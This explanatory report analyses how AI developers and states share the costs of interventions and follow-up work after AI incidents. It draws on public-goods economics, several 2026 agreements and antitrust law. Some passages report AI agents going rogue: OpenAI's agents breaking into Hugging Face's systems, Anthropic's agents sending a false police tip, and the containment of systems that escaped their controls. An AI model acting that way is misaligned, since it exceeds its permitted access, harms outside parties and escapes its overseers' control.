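# Sharing Costs and Follow-up Work in AI Safety Coalitions

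## What does an AI safety coalition do, and what work does it leave behind?

An AI safety coalition is a group of AI developers, states or both that acts jointly against a danger from artificial intelligence while its members remain independent. Its first joint action is called the intervention, such as containing a system that has escaped its controls, disclosing a flaw that several models share, or pausing a kind of training. The follow-up work comes afterwards and is slower. It includes repairing the systems that the incident damaged, watching for a recurrence, compensating those who suffered losses and checking that the remedy works. The intervention and the follow-up work both take money and labour and sometimes involve risk, and burden-sharing is the division of these among the members.

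*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes several ways the companies that build the most capable AI systems could cooperate. They could test models together, tell one another about incidents and near-misses, pool computing power for safety work, set common standards, or agree to pause development if a model breaches a safety threshold. Most of these are routines, but the pause is closest to an intervention because it begins at a definite moment, in response to a specific danger. Felstead argues that a pause provides time for investigation and mitigation. Most of its value therefore lies in this follow-up work, without which a pause only postpones the danger.

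Unlike a regulator, a coalition has little power to compel its members. Barrett explains in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that states can tax, order industries to cut pollution and prosecute those who refuse, but no world government can enforce an agreement among states. Such agreements have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must find it worthwhile to keep them. Companies that cooperate without a contract or law to bind them are in much the same position. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) reviews three kinds of solution to collective action problems, which the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises as government regulation, private markets and community self-organisation. A coalition is mainly self-organisation, even when some of its members are governments.

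A trade association or similar industry body brings its members together and speaks for them, often for years, without acting against any particular danger. The nearest example in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members, as Felstead lists them, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs a research fund and a voluntary information-sharing arrangement about which few details are public. The members of such a body can form a coalition if they decide to act together through it. A single firm's safety programme is simpler because one management controls the budget and the firm has no partner it could leave to pay.

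Many coalitions are also short-lived. *Ad hoc coalitions in global governance* (Reykers et al., 2023) defines ad hoc coalitions as independent bodies that their members set up quickly for one particular task and do not intend to keep for long. Inkstick's *Trust the Process Part II*, which discusses that research, notes that states often dissolve these bodies once the crisis has passed. Follow-up work may therefore come due after the coalition that ordered the intervention has dissolved. A standing coalition avoids this problem, though its members can still lose interest.

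### The main kinds of follow-up work

Six kinds of task recur after incidents. They differ in who benefits and in how easily an outsider could verify that coalition members have done them.

| Follow-up work | Who benefits | How an outsider could tell that it is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing affected systems | Owners and users of those systems, and anyone whom an unrepaired system could harm | Independent testers can no longer reproduce the fault in any system on a public list of those affected |
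| Watching for recurrence | Everyone exposed to the danger, members or not | It has no natural end; an outsider can check for a named body, a budget, regular reports and an agreed review date |
| Compensating victims | The people and organisations that suffered losses | Public accounts show payment of every accepted claim |
| Independent investigation | Other developers, regulators and the public | The investigators publish their findings and state what evidence they could not see or disclose |
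| Retesting | Users of the repaired system, and developers who rely on the same remedy | Testers publish results for the repaired version, obtained under conditions like those of the original failure |
| Upkeep of shared tools | Everyone who uses the tools, including those who pay nothing | It has no natural end; an outsider can check for a maintainer, a current version and money for the next period |

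Barrett's distinction between binary and continuous goods explains part of this pattern. A binary good, such as the eradication of a disease, is either achieved or not, while a continuous good, such as cuts in emissions, comes in larger or smaller amounts. Binary goods are usually easier to supply. Repairing one known fault is nearly binary, but monitoring and upkeep are continuous, so members can reduce them a little each year without ever plainly stopping. The upkeep of shared tools can also be overlooked because the tools resemble natural public goods. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, compares shared testing tools and safety protocols with clean air and a stable climate, but adds that people made the tools and that they "require active maintenance".

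A task can be hard to judge from outside even when it produces something visible, such as a report. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of autonomous-agent incidents, describes an investigation in which outside investigators worked on OpenAI's premises. They produced the fullest account of the incident, but OpenAI could redact non-public information and shaped the emphasis of the final text, and the richest data remains sealed. The existence of a report therefore doesn't establish that the investigation was complete, and OpenAI acknowledged that no agreed standard governs such disclosures.

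### Public goods, free-riding and under-provision

Economists define a public good as a benefit that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. In Barrett's example of star-gazing, if a town dims its lights, every observer sees the meteors better, including those who did nothing about the lights. Because people benefit whether or not they help provide the good, each has a reason to leave that to others. Doing so is called free-riding, and it usually leads to under-provision, the supply of less of the good than would be best for the group as a whole.

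Suppose that five developers would each gain $3 million from a monitoring service that costs $10 million. Together they would gain $15 million, so the service is worth having, but none of them would buy it alone. Barrett concludes that in such cases the good will probably be provided, but only if the beneficiaries coordinate their contributions. If one developer stood to gain $12 million by itself, it might pay the full cost, and the other four would benefit without paying.

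Blomquist and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI safety in general. A company pays the full cost of its own safety measures, but much of the benefit goes to others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise finds "a classic free-rider problem" among frontier AI firms if they are rational and purely self-interested. It compares them with nuclear power firms, which each have a stake in how careful their competitors are because a disaster such as Three Mile Island can make the public lose trust in the whole industry.

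Not all follow-up work fits the model. Compensation goes to particular people, and a dollar paid to one victim cannot go to another. Test results that stay among the members are what economists call a club good: many can use them at once, but outsiders get nothing. These differences matter for burden-sharing because a member that skimps on monitoring still benefits from the monitoring others do, but one that refuses to pay victims gains nothing from its partners' payments except perhaps some shared goodwill. Its refusal leaves a cost with people outside the coalition, who may have no say in its decisions.

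### Three ways in which efforts combine

How strongly members are tempted to free-ride depends on how their efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out three possibilities in 1983, and Varian restates them for computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, using a city's defences as an example. The sum of efforts counts if a wall's strength depends on all the work its builders put in. The weakest effort counts if attackers will come over at the lowest point. The best effort counts if there are several walls and only the highest matters.

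Blomquist and colleagues give an AI safety task for each:

- **Sum of all efforts:** the joint development of standards for assessing safety, which needs contributions from many parties.
- **Weakest effort:** basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI, since unsafe work in one place can endanger the rest.
- **Single best effort:** a breakthrough in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, which others could then adopt.

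Varian's model shows why the distinction matters. Member *i* chooses an effort *xᵢ*, each unit of which costs it *cᵢ*, and receives a value *vᵢ* if the system works. Its expected payoff is

*P(F) vᵢ − cᵢ xᵢ*,

where *F* is the combined effort and *P(F)* the probability that the system works. *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the individual efforts, according to the case.

In an example with five identical members, each values success at 10 and pays 1 per unit of effort. The probability of failure is *e* raised to the power −*F*, so more effort always helps, but by less each time. Under the sum rule, members who consider only their own payoff stop when the probability of failure reaches 1 in 10, because another unit of effort would then bring them less than it costs. The group as a whole values success at 50 and would continue until the probability reached 1 in 50. Under-provision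 therefore makes failure five times as likely as it would be at the group's best level of effort. The gap is the same under the best-effort rule, where one member does all the useful work and stops at 1 in 10.

The gap can close under the weakest-effort rule. All five members must add a unit to raise the minimum by one unit, so the group's cost and benefit are both five times a single member's. The group and the individual therefore both stop at 1 in 10. No member can free-ride, because any member that does less also lowers its own result.

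This good outcome requires members to expect effort from one another and to have similar benefits relative to their costs. Each member only matches the others' effort, so if all expect the rest to do nothing, doing nothing is also stable. Real members also differ, and the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of effort for everyone. Varian finds that when costs vary, a system that depends on the weakest effort becomes less reliable as more members join, while one that depends on the sum of efforts becomes more reliable.

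Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, using players who moved one after another. The theory predicted the least free-riding under the weakest-effort rule and the most under the best-effort rule, and the results strongly confirmed this. The experiments isolate the effect of the rule, but they are weaker evidence about companies that also compete and keep secrets.

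One incident can involve all three rules. If several developers' models share a flaw, a single good team may be enough to devise the fix. If an attacker can choose which model to exploit, protection depends on the developer who is slowest to install that fix. The search for further misuse improves with every member who examines its own records. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a survey of how developers handle reports of flaws, found little evidence that they share these reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same vulnerability. One company may therefore fix the flaw in its own model while another doesn't know it has the same problem.

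### Pledges, assessed contributions and follow-up commitments

Members can pledge a contribution, which means voluntarily promising an amount they choose. They can also agree to assessed contributions, which they are obliged to make and whose size is set by an agreed formula. Such an obligation can still rest on consent. United Nations members, Barrett notes, have a duty to fund the organisation, but no state has to join and the organisation has no power to tax. A member defaults if it fails to deliver its agreed share.

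A follow-up commitment is a promise, made before or during the intervention, to do or fund specified follow-up work. It can be either a pledge or an assessed contribution, since the term refers only to what a member promises and when. A company that promises 5 million dollars "for AI safety" has made a pledge. If it promises, before a joint pause begins, to pay for six months of retesting afterwards, its pledge is also a follow-up commitment. A fixed formula for members' dues may provide a steady income without settling whether any of it will go to repairs.

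Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and said they would aim for a board-level review of compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make the commitments easier for outsiders to check, but the commitments are still voluntary. The milestones concern auditing and internal controls and do not settle who would repair what after an incident.

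### When evidence from other fields applies

Few studies directly examine follow-up work in AI coalitions, but several mention related tasks. *Physical AI* (2026) includes "coordinated corrective updates" among practical tasks for international cooperation, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) mentions "undefined remediation steps" as one place where existing incident procedures may fall short. Neither establishes how a group would pay for this work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and ethics, found that papers on competitive races largely agree that competition undermines precautions, but disagree mainly about whether developers and states can make their cooperation credible and enforceable.

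Much of the evidence about what happens after an intervention therefore comes from military, cybersecurity, environmental and aid operations. These cases are analogies, and they are subject to Barrett's warning that there are "no off-the-shelf cures" because the problems differ. How well a case applies to AI depends on rivalry among members, speed, secrecy, and whether outsiders must do the repair.

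AI developers are intense commercial rivals, and one that reports what went wrong may help a competitor. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can also deter cooperation on safety, even where the fear has little basis. Blomquist and colleagues expect leading powers to resist sharing safety techniques that could also make AI systems more capable. An operation whose members have little to lose from one another's success is therefore not closely comparable to an AI safety coalition, even if it went well.

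Countries negotiating a climate treaty can take years to agree on how to split costs before they come due. A fast-moving AI incident may not allow that time, so infectious disease is a closer comparison. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) points to multinational public health emergency exercises for lessons on testing joint responses before an incident occurs.

Secrecy in AI also has a close parallel in public health. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) broke out, the Chinese authorities concealed it, other countries could not prepare, and the disease spread around the world within weeks. Barrett records that the international rules of the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS. AI developers likewise have no common disclosure standard, and they also have commercial secrets to protect, which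 makes openness harder to secure than in public health.

Finally, a coalition can finish a repair on its own only if the damaged systems belong to its members. Often they do not, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Members can then offer a fix, money or staff, but the owner has to give them access or do the work itself. Cybersecurity has a similar problem, since whoever discovers a flaw in widely used software usually cannot install the fix on other people's machines.

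## What have AI developers and states agreed about costs and later work?

By December 2026, several AI developers had paid into a joint research fund, six had signed an accord with the US president, and others had joined six governments in a declaration on safety. Three of these developers were planning a standards authority. The table compares the arrangements by who pays, what follow-up work the parties owe, when it is due, and what happens if a party defaults.

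| Arrangement | Who pays | Follow-up work owed | By what date | On default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum | Founding members and philanthropists, by donation | None after an incident; the money supports research | None | Donations are voluntary |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Silent; in effect each company pays for its own controls | Fixing problems that the company or its auditor finds | Auditor by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027; no date for repairs | No penalty |
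| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided, probably mostly industry | Rules for reporting incidents; no known duty to repair | Launch hoped for by early 2027 | Powers not yet settled |
| Paris call, November 2026 | No known provision | Monitoring, reporting and joint responses to threats | No known date | Enforcement unclear |
| Open letter on cyber defence, August 2026 | Nobody has promised money | None | None | Nothing to default on |
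| OpenAI and Anthropic's statement on encryption, December 2026 | Silent; in effect each firm pays for its own systems | Moving the two firms' own systems to new encryption | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier | No penalty |

### The Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund is the only arrangement in the table in which several developers have pooled money. It started with more than $10 million and pays for independent research, including outside evaluations of frontier models. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists the Forum's founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) as contributors, along with philanthropic donors such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. These were gifts, so they resemble pledges more than assessed contributions.

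Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, according to its list of announcements, but the Fund's page does not name either as a contributor. If they have given nothing, they can still use the research that their partners paid for. This would be a mild form of free-riding, since anyone outside the Forum can also use published research.

The Meridian Institute ran the Fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum then took over. The companies whose models the research examines now manage the grants through their own association. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, reserves "the remaining funds" for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks, which suggests that the Forum is spending down a fixed sum. Monitoring and the upkeep of shared tools need money every year, so the Fund could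 start such work but could not sustain it without new donations. Because the Fund's purpose is research, a company that needed money to repair damaged systems would have no obvious claim on it.

Members also contribute information. In March 2025, the Forum announced an agreement on sharing it, and in February 2026 it published an update on sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. Such a warning requires little of the sender and may be valuable to the other members, but it doesn't cover the cost of any repairs they then have to make.

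### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team checks that these controls work, an external auditor makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee receives the results.

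According to the passages in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the internal team must ensure that "any issues are remediated", and the board committee has the same duty. The Accord therefore commits each company to follow-up work, but only on its own technology, and it creates no common fund or shared costs.

The word "issues" also may not cover harm to others. If a developer's AI agent damaged another company's servers, the developer could correct the model, tighten its controls and reasonably claim to have remedied the issue while the other company was still rebuilding. Nothing in the published wording gives that company a right to help or compensation.

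According to National Law Review, the Accord includes no penalties, supervising agency or government certification, and it doesn't name auditors or specify what they must test. *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (MercoPress, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Asked about enforcement, he told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). However, the Accord doesn't give any company access to another's records. Rivals have technical knowledge that most officials lack and might enjoy exposing a competitor's failure, but each also has failures of its own that it would rather keep quiet.

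The government has since taken on part of the task. Its new Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials Trump appointed to lead on AI, first met in October. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group asked one official, Emil Michael, to set up ways to report incidents. Also in October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip to a police website. The White House then told the Associated Press that notification and remediation were "not optional", in an article the Los Angeles Times published as *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. When asked how it would monitor the companies, the White House did not answer directly.

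Critics also doubt that the Accord adds much. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, argues that every signatory already operates all four layers. WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* more cautiously describes some of the steps as things the companies already do or have promised before. If so, signing required little of them. The Accord also had no deadlines in September.

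A meeting at the White House on 3 December supplied some. The Standard, carrying a Reuters report, gives the following dates:

- **By 31 December 2026**, the companies form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027**, they have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- **Also by 31 January 2027**, they "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

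The last of these is weaker than the others because a company that promised only to aim for a target can miss it without breaking that promise. None of the dates is a deadline for fixing problems once a company or its auditor has found them.

TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian report on the same meeting, adds that the signatories stressed the need to develop standards for auditing their controls. They are thus due to hire auditors before anyone has agreed what the audits should cover, and early audits may differ so much that outsiders can't compare one company with another.

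TNOnline also reports that the signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord but do not appear in Felstead's 2025 list of Forum members, while Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign. If the Forum's staff do work for the Accord, Forum members will have to decide whether companies outside the Forum should help pay for it.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

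Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a separate body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information revealed the plan's details in September 2026 in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which said that the three companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the same timetable and warns that her publication had not verified it independently. Claims that the authority is already operating therefore appear premature. The choice of the Forum as the Accord's channel in December is also consistent with the authority not existing yet.

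Several of the watchdog's likely tasks relate to follow-up work. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, it would write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, support outside organisations that test models before release, and define what the developers' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice. The last task could matter a great deal, because without a common definition of remediation, an auditor would find it hard to show that a company had broken a promise to "remediate" a problem.

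The planners disagree about whether the authority should also test models itself. The US government already has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but some members of the working group think it lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. If the authority takes on testing, its costs will rise sharply. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose proposal in July led to the plan, wrote that funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry". The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as citing the salaries of skilled staff and the computing power for large-scale tests as the reasons. Neither he nor the reports on the plan specify how the companies would divide the bill.

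The model for the authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that supervises US brokerage firms. FINRA gets its money from the firms it supervises rather than from taxes, mainly through an annual assessment on their revenue, charges for their registered staff and a fee on trades. In this report's terms, these are assessed contributions.

FINRA can collect dues because the law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to be members, and FINRA can suspend a firm that doesn't pay. A suspended firm can lose its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its disciplinary decisions.

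The AI authority would start with none of this. Stan reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Without a law making membership compulsory, a developer that dislikes its dues or an adverse finding could leave and keep selling its models. The authority would resemble FINRA in its tasks and industry funding, but its members' payments would in practice be more like pledges.

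Meta may not join. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Yet Meta signed the Accord, whose signatories agree to meet and establish common standards and best practices. The two positions are compatible only if the standards remain advice that each company can apply in its own way.

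### The Paris call and the August letter

The November 2026 Paris call for AI safety and security is the only arrangement in the table that both states and developers from several countries have joined. BetaKit lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI.

The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down their systems when things go wrong. A shutdown is an intervention in the sense used here, and the call links it to work on "collective responses to emerging threats". The signatories also agreed to continuing tasks: monitoring their systems closely, reporting on them and keeping to common technical standards. The call comes closer than the Accord to treating an incident as the whole group's responsibility. But BetaKit found it unclear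 how anyone would enforce the commitments, and its account mentions no budget and no division of labour between the companies and the states.

The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration when BetaKit reported on it, although it remains open to them. Their absence matters because some kinds of monitoring are only as effective as the weakest effort, and there the signatories can't make up for a missing major developer by working harder. The declaration could still help with tasks that depend on the sum of efforts, such as building a common record of incidents.

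Dozens of companies signed an open letter in August 2026 titled "A call for collective action on cyber defense", according to *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter* (Washenko, 2026). They predicted that attackers would use AI for more numerous and more complicated cyberattacks in the months ahead (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) notes that the letter contained no commitments, deadlines or specific investments. The letter may have helped to persuade others that the danger was real, but it does not change how costs are shared, because it does not require signatories to spend any money on cyber defence.

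### Who dealt with the Hugging Face breach?

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a concrete example of the question of costs, because one company's AI agents damaged systems that another company owned. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026) and OpenAI's technical report on the incident show who did which part of the work.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. Hugging Face therefore handled the first few days of public reporting without OpenAI's help. OpenAI later investigated its own part, two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the incident, and all three published reports on 26 August. OpenAI conceded in its report that it could have reacted sooner, as The Philadelphia Inquirer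 notes.

The investigation and reporting were therefore done fairly quickly, but it is unclear who paid to restore Hugging Face's systems or whether OpenAI offered compensation.

None of the later agreements is known to provide for an owner outside the coalition who has to rebuild. The Accord would have required OpenAI to correct its controls, and the Paris call would have added a duty to warn others early. The Standards Authority might one day prescribe what an incident report must contain. An outside owner would still have to rely on a contract, a negotiated settlement or a lawsuit, and a small company may not have the time or money for a lawsuit.

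Outside investigators may also face legal costs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and AI Central reports that it also plans to compel testimony from METR. That could make the public record more complete, but it could also make independent researchers reluctant to examine future incidents unless someone agrees to cover their legal expenses.

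### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

In early December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, the mathematical methods that keep data secret and confirm who sent it. Each company found them while testing unreleased models. Repairing them involves far more than the two companies. According to their joint statement, published by OpenAI, the weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

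The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, a set of methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The US standards agency has already published standards for it. These methods use different mathematics from the old ones, so they do not share the newly found weaknesses. The remaining step is migration, which means replacing the old methods wherever they are in use.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* also reports that the NSA and two other government offices said in a second statement that the advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. The statements are consistent because an adversary can collect encrypted data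 now and decrypt it later. Someone who delays migration may therefore see no harm for years and still lose the secrets they sent in the meantime.

OpenAI and Anthropic promised to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027. They had previously planned to finish in several years' time. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic detectan vulnerabilidades en criptografía de internet y alertan* (2026) reported that critical systems had already completed the move, but in their statement the companies said only that these systems would finish before the rest, and gave no date. The companies also restricted access to their findings, withheld their methods and promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* treats these safeguards as the main news.

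The statement refers everyone else to the steps the NSA has laid out. It contains no offer of money, staff or tools. Arab News reports that a wider group, which also included Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, said its members were "working to support organizations and governments" in making the change, but the reported wording doesn't specify how much support or what kind.

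Cyber officials in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have set the start of 2031 as the target for the upgrade, mainly for big organisations and operators of critical systems. If both dates hold, the two developers will finish about three and a half years before those organisations are due to. The upgrade will also be harder for some of them. Infobae mentions the NSA's concern about firmware, the basic software inside a device, and about the hardware components that a device's security depends on. An AI company can update its servers centrally, but a hospital or water utility may have to replace equipment it expected to use for many more years.

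Migrating early doesn't fully protect even the developers' own data. A connection can use the new methods only if both ends support them, so a company that has migrated is still exposed whenever it exchanges data with a partner that hasn't. The developers therefore have some self-interest in helping their customers and suppliers migrate, but much less in helping organisations they never deal with.

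It is debatable whether the two companies owe the others more than that. OpenAI's agents caused the damage in the Hugging Face breach, so under the familiar principle that whoever causes harm should pay for it, OpenAI should pay. Here the flaws existed before the models did, and early discovery gives defenders time to act. Charging discoverers for the whole repair would discourage them from looking for flaws or reporting them. On the other hand, AI developers build and sell the kind of system that makes such flaws easier to find, and they warn in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The two companies could contribute in proportion to their ability, for instance by giving small organisations free tools, which would preserve most of the incentive to disclose, but they have not promised to do so.

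### Could joint commitments be illegal collusion?

A developer may decide on its own to pause a model or spend more on safety, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal without examining their effects, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others.

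A joint pause is more exposed to antitrust challenge than any other commitment a safety coalition might make. Companies that agree to withhold better products limit what customers can buy, and a court might see that as a restriction of output. A safety motive is not a complete defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. A short pause that covers only systems with a known fault would be easier to justify than a general agreement to slow down. The Straits Times reports that Amodei called for a slowdown in September and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed the idea. If the companies then slowed down together, a plaintiff could cite this public approval as evidence of an agreement, although it is not an agreement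 in itself.

Common standards also carry the risk that large firms will use them to burden smaller ones. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. AI Central argues that these laboratories already have the teams and committees the Accord requires, while smaller competitors and developers who release their models openly would have to build them. It adds that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the laboratories' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors. The objection has some force when requirements are expensive and do little for safety, but less when any careful developer would need to meet them, especially if dues rise with a company's size and outsiders have a say in the rules.

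The antitrust risk is lower for most follow-up work, because members that jointly pay for repairs, retesting or victims' compensation are not agreeing to sell less or charge more. Sharing technical warnings about a flaw is also fairly safe if the companies don't discuss prices or release plans. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act encourages some joint work by limiting damages to actual losses, instead of the usual triple amount, for joint research ventures that notify the authorities. Developers that hesitate to agree on a pause could therefore still agree on who will pay for repairs, so fear of antitrust law doesn't explain the absence of a repair fund, though it may explain some reluctance to act together.

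The Accord does not change the companies' position under antitrust law, because it is not a statute and a president's signature cannot exempt companies from one. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme did not make the oil companies immune. The signatories' promise to meet and establish standards may help them show a legitimate purpose, but it also gives rivals more occasions to talk to one another. Only Congress could grant an exemption, probably with a government agency to supervise what the companies agreed.

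Current official action against the developers mostly concerns laws other than competition law. The FTC says it is investigating dangers that their technology may pose to consumers. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors, and Hashim and Irwin report that the attorneys general modelled the case on an earlier consumer-protection suit. Neither action depends on whether developers may cooperate on safety. But Ferguson leads an agency that enforces competition law and also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, so companies have reason to take his suspicion of joint standards seriously.

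A company can lower the risk by making a promise on its own. In September, Anthropic committed "unilaterally" to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Such a promise needs no rival's consent and is hard to attack as collusion. This approach works for tasks that a company can carry out and pay for by itself, but to repair a system that several developers' models have damaged, those developers must agree on each one's share.

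## Why would members do too little of the later work?

Coalition members can neglect follow-up work even when each is honest, well informed and would be better off if everyone did it. An invented example with four equal developers shows how a group could pay for an intervention and then not do the follow-up work.

### Four developers, two phases

Suppose an intervention costs $8 million in total. If the four developers raise less than that, it fails, they lose the money they put in, and each loses a further $5 million.

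If each developer pays $2 million, none can do better by changing only its own choice, because a developer that kept its $2 million would make the intervention fail and lose $5 million. Game theorists call such a situation an equilibrium. Nobody paying is also an equilibrium. A developer that expects the other three to pay nothing would have to spend $8 million to avoid a $5 million loss, so it pays nothing too.

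Some equilibria are unequal. Two developers could pay $4 million each while the others pay nothing, because each payer would still rather spend $4 million than lose $5 million. The members may therefore quarrel over shares. Once they settle the shares, though, each payer wants to pay as long as it believes the other payers will, and a meeting or a public announcement may be enough to convince it.

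In the follow-up phase, each developer can do up to 10 units of work, such as monitoring or retesting. Each unit costs the developer that does it $1 million and is worth $0.4 million to each of the four developers, so the group gets $1.6 million in value for every $1 million spent. The table shows the results when each developer does either all 10 units or none.

| Developers that do the work | Result for each developer that works | Result for each developer that does nothing |
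|---|---|---|
| 4 | $6m gain | – |
| 3 | $2m gain | $12m gain |
| 2 | $2m loss | $8m gain |
| 1 | $6m loss | $4m gain |
| 0 | – | $0 |

Each developer gets $6 million if they all do the full work and nothing if none of them do any, yet each does best by doing none. A developer pays $1 million for each unit of work and gets back only $0.4 million, so doing all 10 units leaves it $6 million worse off, whatever the others do. If it does no work while the others do all of theirs, it gets $12 million instead of $6 million. Trust does not solve this problem, because a developer that is certain its partners will do their work still gains by doing none itself.

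In general, let *n* be the number of equal members, *c* the cost of a unit of work and *v* its value to each member. Self-interested members leave worthwhile work undone when

*v < c < nv*.

Under this condition, the work is worth its cost to the group (the right-hand part) but not to any single member (the left-hand part). Here, 0.4 < 1 < 1.6. For an intervention that costs *C* in total and spares each member a loss of *L*, everyone paying equally and no one paying are both equilibria when *C/n ≤ L ≤ C*.

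A coalition that stops after the intervention can still look successful. Each of the four developers has paid $2 million to avoid losing $5 million, and few outsiders will notice the $24 million in joint gains they passed up. The example best fits continuous tasks such as monitoring and upkeep. A repair that depends on the weakest effort is more like the intervention, since the outcome depends on every member doing its share.

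### What does passing time add?

The example treats each phase as a single decision, but real follow-up work can last for months or years, and alarm fades in that time. Olson and Zeckhauser reasoned in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) that a country normally spends less on its own defence when an ally provides more, except in all-out war or extreme insecurity, when it may put everything the ally's contribution saves it back into defence. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while growing American mobilisation strengthened its side.

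AI developers may behave the same way in the first days after a serious incident, adding to one another's efforts instead of relying on them. By the time most of the follow-up work has to be done, the temptation to rely on others has probably returned. Members may also value the work less. If the four developers come to think a unit is worth only $0.2 million to each of them, its apparent value to the group falls to $0.8 million, and they may agree that it isn't worth doing. That decision would be sensible if the danger had shrunk, but not if they had only stopped paying attention to it.

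Members may also wait for one another. In *Joint Projects without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) studied partners who take turns contributing to a project and can neither make enforceable contracts nor recover what they put in. They found that such partners may fail to complete worthwhile projects.

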